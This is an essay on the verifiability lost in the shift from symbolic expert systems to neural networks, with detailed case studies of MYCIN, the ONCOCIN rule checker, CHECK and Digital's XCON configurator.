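# The move from symbolic AI to neural networks and the loss of verifiability

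## What verifying an AI system means, and the two shifts being compared

Symbolic AI and neural networks are the two main approaches to building artificial intelligence. A symbolic system works from explicit symbols, rules and logical statements, most of which people write by hand. A neural network is a function made of many simple numerical units, and training sets the numbers inside it from data. Symbolic systems dominated the field in the 1970s and 1980s. Neural networks have since taken over most of it, which has made verification harder. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do.

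A second change of method came later, when language models trained on large amounts of text replaced agents that learn by trial and error as the leading kind of AI system. The first change made AI systems harder to verify, but many people who work on AI safety think the second made their job easier. Both changes bear on whether today's ways of checking AI systems will still work after the next change of method.

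### One rule and one unit

An expert system is a symbolic program that applies a store of if-then rules, which its builders take from human specialists. A bank might own one that contains this rule:

*IF the applicant's yearly income is below 20,000 AND the loan is above 100,000, THEN refuse.*

A loan officer knows what both conditions mean and can work out which applicants the rule excludes. The full set of such rules is the rule base. A separate program, the inference engine, finds the rules that match a case and applies them. Dhar's *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* explains that this design keeps the knowledge apart from the program that uses it.

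A single unit of a neural network does arithmetic. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. With two inputs the unit then computes

max(0, b + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂).

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes two tiny networks of the same shape, each with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. In the first, every weight is 1, −1 or 0. The hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂), and the output adds the first two results and subtracts the third. The last two terms combine to give x₂, so the output is max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. A reader can confirm by hand that this holds for all numbers.

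The other network has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what it computes. It gives 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, each close to the larger input. But for −5 and −3 it gives 0.07, which is not close to −3, because all three units output zero and only the final bias remains.

### Verification, validation, testing, inspection, explanation

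*Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) repeats an old slogan that verification means "building the system right" and validation means "building the right system". For the bank's program, verification means showing that it refuses exactly the applicants whom the written policy excludes, and validation means showing that the policy is a sound and lawful way to lend. Usage has varied. *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988), a report for NASA, describes verification as a mostly manual comparison of each document, and finally the code, with the document above it, and validation as running the finished code against the user's original requirements. Both usages distinguish whether a system meets its specification from whether anyone wanted that specification.

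Formal verification uses mathematical proof to verify a system for every input in a stated range. A program can check each step of the proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) warns that such a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification. If the bank's policy is discriminatory, a valid proof shows only that the program follows that policy.

Testing means running the system on chosen cases. Stachowitz, who worked at Lockheed on a set of checking tools for expert systems, said its purpose is to find errors. Testing works on any system that produces outputs, whatever is inside it, but it doesn't establish how the system behaves on other cases. Bollig's opaque network is fairly accurate on three positive pairs and fails on a negative one. A formal check of this network against the specification "within 0.5 of the larger input, for all inputs from −10 to 10" would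 find the failure, because it would have to cover negative numbers too.

Inspection means reading a system's parts and identifying what each one does. Explanation is narrower and gives an account of why the system produced one particular output. That account may come from the system itself or from someone studying it, and it may convince people without matching the computation. None of these implies the others. The opaque little network is hard to inspect, but with three units it is small enough to check exactly. A person can also read every rule in a rule base and still fail to foresee how thousands of them combine.

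### What verification needs

A proof about software depends on a property, a model, assumptions, abstractions and a match between what was proved and the system in use, according to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026). For comparing AI systems built decades apart, four requirements are enough:

1. a specification;
2. parts with a known meaning;
3. a check that finishes in feasible time;
4. a system that stays fixed after the check.

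**Specification.** Expert systems were often poorly specified. Rushby found that AI software generally had no specifications at all, so failures could go unnoticed because users didn't know the correct answer. He proposed separating how well a system should perform, which people may only be able to describe by comparison with an expert, from how badly it is allowed to perform. His example was a program from SRI, the institute where he worked, that planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft. The best loading plan was hard to define, but the aircraft had to stay balanced at every stage as the crew dropped cargo in flight, and a second program could compute whether it would.

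Image classifiers raise the same difficulty. Bollig observes that it is extremely hard to state mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. People can still specify narrower properties, for example that small changes to an image should not entirely change its classification. With either method, then, people can usually specify only part of what they want. Where no specification exists, a program can still compare rules with one another and flag conflicts, as one did for the cancer-treatment adviser ONCOCIN. O'Keefe and O'Leary call such findings anomalies because some are errors and others are intended.

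**Known meaning.** The checker must at least know what the inputs and outputs stand for. A rule about income meets this condition easily. A network that reads camera images takes in brightness values, and no single value means "pedestrian". If the parts inside the system also have known meanings, people can establish something about each part and then about the combination. Dhar contrasts the self-contained pieces of knowledge in an expert system with the relationships in a deep network, which are "smeared across the weights".

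Verification also has to finish in a feasible amount of time. A rule base with 200 independent yes-or-no conditions allows 2²⁰⁰ cases, roughly 10⁶⁰, which is too many to run, so a checker has to exploit the structure of the rules. Neural networks have a similar problem. Each ReLU unit outputs either zero or a positive number, so three units allow at most 8 combinations and three hundred allow at most about 10⁹⁰. Practical networks can have millions of parameters. Clever methods avoid most of the combinations, but they leave little room before verification takes too long.

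Verification applies to a fixed system. Developers of expert systems usually began with a prototype and kept extending it, a practice Rushby called "tinkering". O'Keefe and O'Leary note that this made it hard to know when to validate. Still, an edit to a rule is local and visible, even if its effects spread. Retraining a network can change every weight at once, and then a proof about the old weights no longer applies.

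### From rules to networks, and from agents to language models

Expert systems reached their height in the 1980s, and their market crashed towards the end of that decade, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, a history column in *Communications of the ACM*, recounts how companies kept using the idea in the 1990s under the name "business logic", and rules stayed central to network security. Research moved to statistical methods. Since the 1970s a group at IBM had been building speech recognition on the probability that one word follows another, estimated from large bodies of text. By about 1992 statistical parsing had displaced handwritten rules in mainstream language research.

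Neural networks returned more slowly. In 1986 a paper in *Nature* showed how to train networks with several layers. Ten years later a digit reader from Bell Labs went into commercial check-reading machines. The turning point came in 2012, when a network called AlexNet entered ImageNet, a contest for programs that sort photographs into a thousand categories. Its error rate was 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up, and by the following year almost every entrant used neural networks. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, then spread through the field.

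Going by these dates, some of the loss of readability came before neural networks became dominant. Haigh writes that the weights in statistical methods in general have "no documented correspondence to specific pieces of knowledge". Michie (1985) had already complained about a chess program by Ken Thompson that contained no neural network. It drew its answers from a huge stored table, and nobody could learn anything from reading the table.

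The second shift took place within deep learning, from reinforcement-learning agents to pretrained language models. Reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, were some of the best-known systems of the 2010s. These agents beat human champions at Go and at the video game StarCraft II. Pretrained language models, which are networks that learn to predict text from very large collections of human writing, became prominent later. Dhar dates their arrival in public attention to 2023, with ChatGPT. Their weights are no easier to read than those of a Go program. The argument that they made safety easier rests on what people can see from outside, since a language model takes instructions in ordinary words and can write out its reasoning before it answers. The two approaches also overlap, because developers use reinforcement learning to adjust language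 models after the first round of training.

### Warnings before the change

The loss of verifiability surprised few people who worked on safety-critical software. Muehlhauser (2013) collected their statements a year after AlexNet in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He could not identify a consensus, so he described "one common view". On this view, testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, and a system that people can read allows further kinds of checking. Logic-based methods are typically more readable than statistical ones, but statistical methods are more widely used, and many of the most useful methods are among the least readable.

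The people he quoted include Margaret Boden, who asked in 1977 for programs that were "intelligible and explicit", and Blay Whitby, who wrote in 1996 that the safety problems of symbolic AI were "as nothing" compared with those of newer approaches such as neural networks. Whitby wrote that people could test the newer software on a number of cases but would typically never know exactly how it worked.

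Muehlhauser also quoted a thought experiment from *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011). A bank uses a learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications. The algorithm never receives the applicants' race, but approvals for black applicants still fall. Finding out why may be nearly impossible if the algorithm is a complicated neural network, but if it is a decision tree, a chain of readable yes-or-no questions, an auditor may discover that it relies on the addresses of applicants who come from poor areas.

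These warnings do not prove that the older systems were well understood or well verified. Rushby quoted the software engineer David Parnas, who held that programs built by adding a rule for each unhandled case usually end up poorly understood and hard to predict. At about the same time, Culbert and colleagues (1987) argued more hopefully in *Approaches to the verification of rule-based expert systems* that verification was possible, and perhaps easier than for conventional code, if developers documented their requirements properly. By Rushby's account, they mostly had not. Formal proof was scarce in ordinary software too. According to a 1995 article that Muehlhauser quotes, formal methods were applied to only about a tenth of the code in CICS, a transaction-processing system often cited as a major success for those methods.

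Muehlhauser attached three caveats to the common view, the most important of which concerns size. He said that a logical system with 200 rules may be easier to understand than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but asked whether the same holds for 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. (A Bayesian network is a graph of variables joined by probabilities, and is not a neural network.) He suggested that people can at least query the Bayesian network about what it "believes" on some subject. O'Keefe and O'Leary had raised a similar doubt based on practice, that small rule bases may be easy to verify but large ones have the same problems as any large software project. Muehlhauser's other two caveats were that the label "logic-based" may not reliably predict how readable a system is, and that some apparent readability may come from a good user interface.

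Commenters on the forum LessWrong debated the question of size when discussing *Transparency in safety-critical systems*. One objected that a query about "X" works only if the network has a node that means exactly X and people know which node it is, whereas with rules they can prove what follows about X. Another answered that Bayesian networks can handle many queries that match no single node. They disagreed more sharply about whether reading helps at all. One commenter argued that comments and variable names lead reviewers to see what the programmer meant to write. Someone replied that the benefit comes from letting a machine reason over the internal structure, since tests cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs. By that reasoning, 100,000 rules are worth having in readable form even if no person can hold them in mind, as long as a program can check them.

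### The argument from precedent

The two shifts support an argument about the future of AI safety, which has six premises:

1. Working symbolic systems met the four requirements well enough for people to verify them in part.
2. The neural networks that took over their tasks meet those requirements less well.
3. The change of method caused the difference; harder tasks and larger systems do not account for it.
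4. Builders changed method for the sake of performance and cost, and a loss that specialists had foreseen did not stop them.
5. The later change, from reinforcement-learning agents to language models, made AI systems easier to oversee, although nobody made it for that reason.
6. The next change of method will come about in the same way.

If all six hold, the next change could make AI easier or harder to verify, and it may break checks that rely on a feature of today's systems.

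The claim that the change of method caused the loss of verifiability is the most open to challenge. Nobody could write down what a dog looks like for a symbolic program either, so for such tasks, some of the verifiability that seems to have been lost may never have existed. Researchers still dispute how much of the loss was avoidable. Lending is a better test, because a rule base and a neural network can both decide on the same mortgage applications, and the network is plainly harder to audit.

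## Medical rule bases that could be read and checked: MYCIN and ONCOCIN

The Stanford medical programs MYCIN and ONCOCIN show how well people could read and check a rule base built for demanding work. MYCIN recommended antibiotics for serious infections, first for those of the blood and later for meningitis. ONCOCIN advised on the treatment of cancer patients in clinical trials. Their builders published a good deal about both programs, including criticism, and *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects the main papers.

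### One MYCIN rule

Put into plain English, MYCIN's Rule 009 runs:

*IF the organism is gram-negative AND its shape is a coccus, THEN its identity is Neisseria (0.8).*

Both conditions describe what a laboratory technician sees under a microscope. Gram-negative bacteria do not hold a certain violet dye, and a coccus is a round bacterium. Neisseria is a group of bacteria that includes one cause of meningitis.

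The number at the end is the certainty factor. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, defines it as the strength of belief in the conclusion if the conditions were definitely true. The program stores the rule in the programming language LISP, with the conclusion written as (CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800). CNTXT stands for the organism under discussion, TALLY for how certain the conditions are in the present case, and 800 for the certainty factor of 0.8. MYCIN's builders composed all the rules from a library of 60 basic functions. Each function had a fill-in-the-blank template that the program used to translate any rule into English, so doctors could read the same rules that the inference engine applied.

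The certainty factor is harder to interpret than the words around it. In one consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN listed eight possible identities for a single organism, starting with E. coli at 0.74, Bacteroides at 0.7 and Klebsiella at 0.4. The eight figures add up to 2.51, although the probabilities of mutually exclusive identities cannot add up to more than 1. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that in many of MYCIN's rules the number combines how likely a diagnosis is with how important it is to consider it when choosing a treatment. An expert can find 0.8 reasonable, but there is no single measurable quantity to compare it with.

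### Asking WHY and HOW

MYCIN works backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looks up the rules that could settle the goal. If a condition in one of those rules is still unknown, finding out whether it holds becomes a new goal, which the program pursues through further rules or by asking the doctor. The program keeps a record, called the history tree, of the rules it tried for each goal, whether they succeeded, and why any failed.

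Scott and colleagues print part of a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. MYCIN displays Rule 037 and lists the conditions it has already established, which are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). It lists the remaining condition separately. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up one goal and shows that Rule 003 uses the family to determine which organism this is.

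Typing HOW moves down the tree, where every chain ends in a rule someone wrote or a fact someone entered. If the doctor asks how the program established that the organism is facultative, the answer is Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). For the gram stain, the answer is "You said so", with the number of the question where the doctor entered it.

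Doctors could also ask questions after the consultation, including why MYCIN had not reached a particular conclusion. When one asked why it had ruled out Streptococcus, the program cited Rule 033, the only rule that could have identified the organism as Streptococcus. That rule requires a coccus, and this organism was a rod. The program could also print how the certainty for E. coli had built up. The doctor had entered a certainty of 0.3 in answer to question 9, and three rules then raised it to 0.47, 0.55 and finally 0.74. Someone who thought 0.74 was too high could see which rules to examine.

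These explanations described the rules exactly because the program took them from the rules themselves. It could not do the same for the inference engine, so programmers hand-coded the explanation routines from their own understanding of how the engine chose and tried rules. If someone later changed the engine without updating the routines, the explanations would become wrong without any warning.

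### The ONCOCIN rule checker

Much of the knowledge that ONCOCIN's builders needed was already written down. Each clinical experiment followed a protocol, a document, often 40 to 60 pages long, that set out the drugs, the tests and when to change a dose. Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues, in *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, explain that a major cancer centre might use 30 to 60 protocols at once. Doctors in a busy clinic relied on memory, so some patients received too much or too little treatment. Stanford oncologists helped turn the protocols into rules. Encoding the most complex protocol, for a type of lung cancer, took a month.

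ONCOCIN's rules were also stricter than MYCIN's and had no certainty factors. Each rule gave one definite value to one parameter, such as the dose, and applied in a stated context, such as a particular drug within a drug combination. Once a rule succeeded, the program tried no other rules for that parameter.

Rules of this form fit into tables. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, describe a program that built such tables and searched them for four kinds of fault:

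- conflict, where two rules succeed in the same situation but give different results;
- redundancy, where two rules succeed in the same situation and give the same result;
- subsumption, where two rules give the same result but one has extra conditions, so that whenever it succeeds the other does too;
- a missing rule, where a situation calls for a result and no rule supplies it.

The program first groups the rules that set the same parameter in the same context. For each group, it finds all the conditions that the rules use, lists every combination of their values in a table, and enters the result that each applicable rule would give. Finally, it marks the faults and displays the table.

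In an invented example, four rules set a dose as a percentage of the previous one, based on the patient's white cell count (low, medium or normal) and whether the patient has recently had radiation.

1. IF the count is low, THEN give 50 percent.
2. IF the count is low AND there was recent radiation, THEN give 50 percent.
3. IF the count is medium AND there was recent radiation, THEN give 75 percent.
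4. IF there was recent radiation, THEN give 50 percent.

Three values of the first condition and two of the second make six combinations.

| White cell count | Recent radiation | Rules that apply | Result | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | 1, 2, 4 | 50, 50, 50 | Redundancy; rules 1 and 4 each subsume rule 2 |
| Low | No | 1 | 50 | None |
| Medium | Yes | 3, 4 | 75, 50 | Conflict |
| Medium | No | None | None | Missing rule |
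| Normal | Yes | 4 | 50 | None |
| Normal | No | None | None | Missing rule |

Whoever wrote these rules may have thought it too obvious to mention that a patient with a normal count and no radiation gets the full dose. The gap for a medium count looks more like an oversight. The fifth row passes because the checker compares the rules only with one another, although halving the dose for a patient with a normal count could be the wrong treatment. Even for ONCOCIN, which was based on a written protocol, an oncologist had to compare the rules with that protocol.

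Suwa and colleagues take their example from ONCOCIN. Seven rules set the dose of the drug cytoxan within a drug combination called CVP, using three conditions with two values each, which gives eight possible cases. Someone had just added one rule and deleted another. The checker found that Rules 600 and 69 conflicted, that Rules 667 and 67 were redundant, and that two cases had no rule. It did not flag Rule 76, which gave a different dose from Rule 80 in the same case, because Rule 76 was a default that applied only when the ordinary rules failed. Two more cases were covered only by this default, and the checker did not flag them either. The table alone could not show whether the expert had meant the default to cover them or had forgotten to write a rule.

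Suwa and colleagues observe that even hundreds of test runs rarely guarantee that a rule base is free of errors. Their checker covers every combination in a table, needs no patient data, and can run before the inference engine is finished. For these four faults, within one group of rules, this check amounts to a small formal verification. But each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows. The method also assumes that every value is certain, whereas with MYCIN's certainty factors, several rows of a table could be partly true at once.

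A person still had to judge most of the findings, because only conflicts were always errors. Redundant rules do little harm in a system that stops at the first successful rule, unless someone later changes one and forgets the other. In a system with certainty factors, they cause the same evidence to be counted twice. When one rule subsumes another, an expert might have written both on purpose so that the narrower rule adds a little weight. Some "missing" combinations cannot occur, and *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the article by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, gives pregnant men and alcoholic infants as examples.

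The team ran the checker repeatedly while building ONCOCIN. It found missing rules that the oncology expert had overlooked, as well as conflicting and redundant rules, most of which were in the wrong table because someone had given them the wrong context. Once, it proposed a rule for a combination that made no medical sense. When the team discussed why, they realised that several yes-or-no parameters were really different values of a single parameter. The doctors and programmers also found the tables much easier to read than the individual rules. Suwa and colleagues were judging their own tool and do not count the errors. Their account is good evidence that the method caught real mistakes in a medical rule base, but it does not show how many it missed.

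### CHECK and faults that run through several rules

Because the ONCOCIN checker examined each group of rules separately, it could not find faults between rules in different groups. Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1985), in *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness*, extended the method in a program called CHECK. They wrote it for rule bases that used Lockheed's expert system shell, a general-purpose inference engine to which developers add their own rules. CHECK looked for the same four faults, as well as circular rules, unreachable clauses and dead-end clauses. It also drew a chart showing which rules depended on others.

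MYCIN also had a circular chain of rules. In Scott and colleagues' example, identifying an organism led to Rule 021, which required information about an earlier organism with possibly the same identity. That led through Rule 005 to whether the organism grows in oxygen, then through Rule 031 to its family, and then to Rule 112, which required the organism's identity. MYCIN detected the circle during the consultation and left out Rule 112. With a program like CHECK, a builder could find a circle from the rules alone, before any consultation. A dead end is a condition that the program can never settle, because no rule reaches a conclusion about it and the program cannot ask the user.

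*Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987), the second article on CHECK, adds unnecessary conditions to the list of faults CHECK looks for. If two rules are identical except that one requires recent radiation and the other requires its absence, the radiation condition makes no difference and can be removed from both. CHECK also flagged values that no rule used and values that were illegal for their parameter, which would catch many spelling mistakes. By 1987, the developers had run it on a wide variety of rule bases.

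The survey *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* notes that a redundant rule may also be a sign of missing knowledge. Rule 4 in the invented group could be an example. If its author meant it only for patients with a normal count but left that condition out, the omission would explain both the overlap with rule 1 and the conflict with rule 3.

### Testing MYCIN against specialists

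A rule base can pass all of these checks and still recommend the wrong drug, so MYCIN's developers had to test its advice by comparing it with that of doctors. The first study, on blood infections, gave encouraging results, but they were hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed with one another about the best treatment.

*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) was the second study, and it was blinded. A version appears in Buchanan and Shortliffe's book as *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. The researchers ran MYCIN on a written summary of each case that stopped before treatment began. They gave the same summaries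 to five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in the field, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. The treatment the patient had actually received served as a tenth prescription for each case.

Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on the management of meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They did not know who had written each prescription, or that one of the ten prescribers was a computer program. For each case, they first wrote their own treatment, then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

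| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
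| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist, so it is safer to say that it performed at the level of the Stanford specialists than that it beat them. The differences across all ten prescribers were statistically significant, but the student and the resident account for part of that. MYCIN also used fewer drugs than the doctors who had treated the patients. Those doctors never missed a treatable cause either, but in eight cases they had prescribed two or three drugs, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

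The judges still rejected MYCIN's advice in 28 of 80 ratings, and in three cases the advice did not win a majority. In all three, MYCIN had recommended penicillin alone. In one, a case of meningococcal meningitis, four judges had also chosen penicillin, while the other four wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism. Because the specialists were evenly split, there was no agreed answer to verify the program against, and a panel of judges was the best available substitute.

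Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases are few, and explain that they wanted difficult ones and that the judges had limited time. They mention further tests on several hundred cases that confirmed the system's competence. None of these tests shows how patients would have fared if doctors had followed MYCIN's advice. In 1976 Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues described MYCIN as running in a research setting and said that routine clinical use depended on further evaluation. Three years later, Yu and colleagues were still calling for studies in a clinical environment.

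The study did not use MYCIN's readable rules, which are more useful after a test has found a mistake. MYCIN's developers had a program called TEIRESIAS that let an expert who disagreed with a diagnosis trace it to the rules responsible and change, delete or add rules.

### What the rules left out

Clancey found the limits of that readability when he built GUIDON, a program to tutor medical students using MYCIN's rules. He was surprised at how little the existing explanations could help a student, since rules that came from experts should in theory have been good teaching material. In his critique, first published in 1983, he traced the problem to the rules themselves.

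One rule amounted to "do not prescribe tetracycline to a patient under 8 years old". Tetracycline is an antibiotic that settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken a child's teeth, but the rule omits this explanation. A doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, for instance when the infection could kill the child and stained teeth are a minor concern. Someone who has only the rule can follow it exactly but can't tell when to break it.

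A less obvious problem is that rule 535 does not explain its conditions or its conclusion. It has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. If all five hold, the rule gives evidence for two kinds of bacteria. All five are written the same way, but only the last is evidence for those bacteria. The first three place the rule at a certain stage of the diagnosis, and their order affects which questions the program asks first. The age condition keeps the program from asking about a child's drinking. The rule also leaves out the medical argument, which is that alcoholics are more likely to inhale bacteria from the mouth and throat into the lungs and have weaker defences against infection.

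MYCIN also could not give a good reason for the order in which it tried its rules. For each goal, it tried them in numerical order, which reflected when people had entered them. If a student asked why the program considered alcoholism before steroids, the true answer was that Rule 535 comes before Rule 543. At a higher level, the program followed a sensible plan, from "is there an infection?" down to particular bacteria. Nobody had written this plan down, so Clancey had to reconstruct it by diagramming how the rules called one another.

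When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. Clancey argued that the steps between an observation and a conclusion stay the same from one patient to the next, so an experienced doctor stops going through them. A rule base built from interviews with experts therefore records their shortcuts. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a report version of his article, maintains that only the underlying knowledge of disease can justify such shortcuts.

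Shortcuts fail when circumstances change. Clancey's example is a type of meningitis caused by Coccidioides, an organism found in California's San Joaquin Valley. Doctors expected it in people who had been there. Then unusual winds carried the organism to the San Francisco Bay Area, and cases appeared there too. A doctor who understands how the disease spreads can make sense of these cases, but MYCIN's rules offered no way to do so.

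Even the meaning of a term could change over time. MYCIN had a parameter for whether an organism was "significant", which came to cover both evidence of infection and a culture free of contamination. The program could still give the right advice, because the rules that set the parameter were consistent with those that used it. But people found the rules harder to understand and change. The table checks would not have detected the problem, since the parameter kept its name and permitted values.

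Clancey wanted MYCIN's reasons and strategy recorded alongside its shortcuts, but he did not think it should have reasoned from causes throughout. Many steps in the course of an infection cannot be observed directly, and a student who always starts from first principles will be slow to reach a diagnosis. He wrote one program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. With a colleague, he also reorganised the rule base into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which kept medical facts separate from the strategy for using them. This took many hours of consulting the people who had written the original rules, because they could explain what each condition was for.

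## Rule bases too large to check by reading: XCON and Cyc

Clancey could repair MYCIN's rules because the people who had written them could still tell him what each condition was for. Such explanations are harder to get as a rule base grows and its maintainers change. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to configure its machines, and XCON grew from a few hundred rules to several thousand while factories depended on it. Its history is a good test of whether people could verify a symbolic system large enough to be useful.

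### Configuring a VAX

Digital let customers assemble their own VAX computers from a long list of options, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Orders often left out parts that other parts needed. XCON read an order, added what was missing, and drew diagrams showing where each of the 90 or so components belonged. It began at Carnegie Mellon University under the name R1, and McDermott, in *The Formative Years* (1981), tells how he built it. One of its rules, shortened, runs:

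*IF the current task is putting modules into backplanes, AND the next module is a terminal interface with no panel space yet, AND a suitable backplane has enough free slots, THEN start checking for panel space.*

A backplane is a board with slots that modules plug into. The rules' conditions refer to working memory, which holds facts about the current order, such as its components, the partial configuration and the current task. In each cycle the interpreter, XCON's inference engine, compares the rules with working memory, chooses one whose conditions hold, and carries out its action. The action changes working memory, so different rules may match in the next cycle. A typical order took about 1,000 steps.

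McDermott had planned for some of XCON's rules to propose a configuration and others to test it. He dropped the plan for testing rules when he found that XCON never needed to undo a step if it had enough knowledge to take the right one each time. This made the program simpler, but the correctness of its output then depended entirely on the rules that produced it.

### How Digital tested it

In the autumn of 1979, when XCON had about 750 rules, Digital gave it the 50 most recent orders and asked six experts to check the results. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. XCON made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, so at least 38 of the 50 orders were right. Ten of the mistakes concerned details finer than human configurers worked out. Digital decided to put the program to work.

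XCON's results over the next eight months disappointed many people there. Digital had expected it to get at least 90 percent of orders right, but between May and December 1980 the factories filed problem reports on about 40 percent. The reports fell fairly evenly into five classes: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the input, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. If each class made up a fifth, faults in XCON's rules or data affected roughly a quarter of all orders. McDermott's explanation was that 50 orders had been a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

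XCON became reliable because people kept correcting it. A technical editor examined its diagrams before anyone assembled the machine, and each confirmed fault led to a change in the rules or the data. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) reports that the program was by then configuring over 97 percent of VAX-11 orders. It was a clear success, but the evidence for its reliability came from testing and supervised use, neither of which needed readable rules.

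### How one rule changes another

Whether XCON's readable rules could be corrected safely depends on how the interpreter chose between them when several matched at once. McDermott writes that the choice often made no difference, but that XCON relied heavily on one strategy for choosing. If one rule matched all the facts that another matched and some others, the interpreter treated it as the special case and applied it first.

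Suppose, in an invented example, that a rule base contains these two rules:

- A: *IF the task is placing modules, AND a module is waiting, AND a slot is free, THEN put the module in the slot.*
- B: *IF the task is placing modules, AND a module is waiting, AND a slot is free, AND the module needs a panel, THEN reserve the panel.*

When a module needs a panel, both rules match. B goes first because it matches the same three facts as A and one more. Suppose a maintainer learns that modules sometimes overload the power supply and adds a sensible condition to A, *AND the power supply has current to spare*. Each rule now matches a fact that the other does not, so neither is a special case of the other and the interpreter needs another way to choose. According to *Conflict Resolution*, a set of lecture notes on OPS5, the language of the later XCON, the interpreter favours rules that match the facts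 most recently added to working memory. If the fact about the power supply was added last, A goes first, and the program may place the module without reserving a panel. Making A stricter can therefore stop B from working, even though B is unchanged.

Neither rule mentions the other, so a person reading them one at a time would not see the problem. A rule's author also has to manage the order of work by hand. *OPS-5 Rules*, from the same lecture notes, gives a made-up rule in XCON's style that chooses a power supply for a cabinet. Two of its conditions concern current and space. The rest checks that the right goal is active, deletes that goal, subtracts the space used and sets the next goal. Much of the rule is therefore instructions for the interpreter rather than knowledge about power supplies.

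The table check that worked for ONCOCIN does not work for rules like XCON's, because whether one applies depends on which rules have run before it. McDermott estimated that each of the roughly 1,000 steps had three possible paths on average. If the choices were independent, there would be 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁴⁷⁷.

XCON also provides evidence on the other side. In 1980 the factories asked for a way to configure an incomplete order without adding the missing parts, and later for configurations tailored to one customer. Nobody had planned for either. The first took about 50 new rules and the second about 100, and McDermott reports that the existing rules needed virtually no change. Each customer rule applied in a particular situation and altered working memory, and the ordinary rules then ran as usual.

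So rules could stay fairly independent when their authors kept them apart, at least in a rule base of 850 rules. McDermott had also just rewritten the whole program. The 1979 version had grown by small additions, and he found it "convoluted", with clusters of rules where one general rule would do. Four people each spent about a month on the rewrite, which cut the rules from 750 to 500 and added some capabilities. He expected to need at least one more rewrite.

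### 6,200 rules and a new language

XCON grew too large to stay that tidy. Bobrow and colleagues put it at about 3,500 rules and mention that maintainers sometimes had to redesign a set of rules because of interactions with earlier ones. They judged the upkeep costly but well worth it. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year.

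| When | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype |
| September 1979 | 750 | Version that Digital tested |
| Mid-1980 | 500 | After the rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all Digital's US assembly plants |
| 1986 | 3,500 | Figure in Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Figure in Soloway and colleagues |

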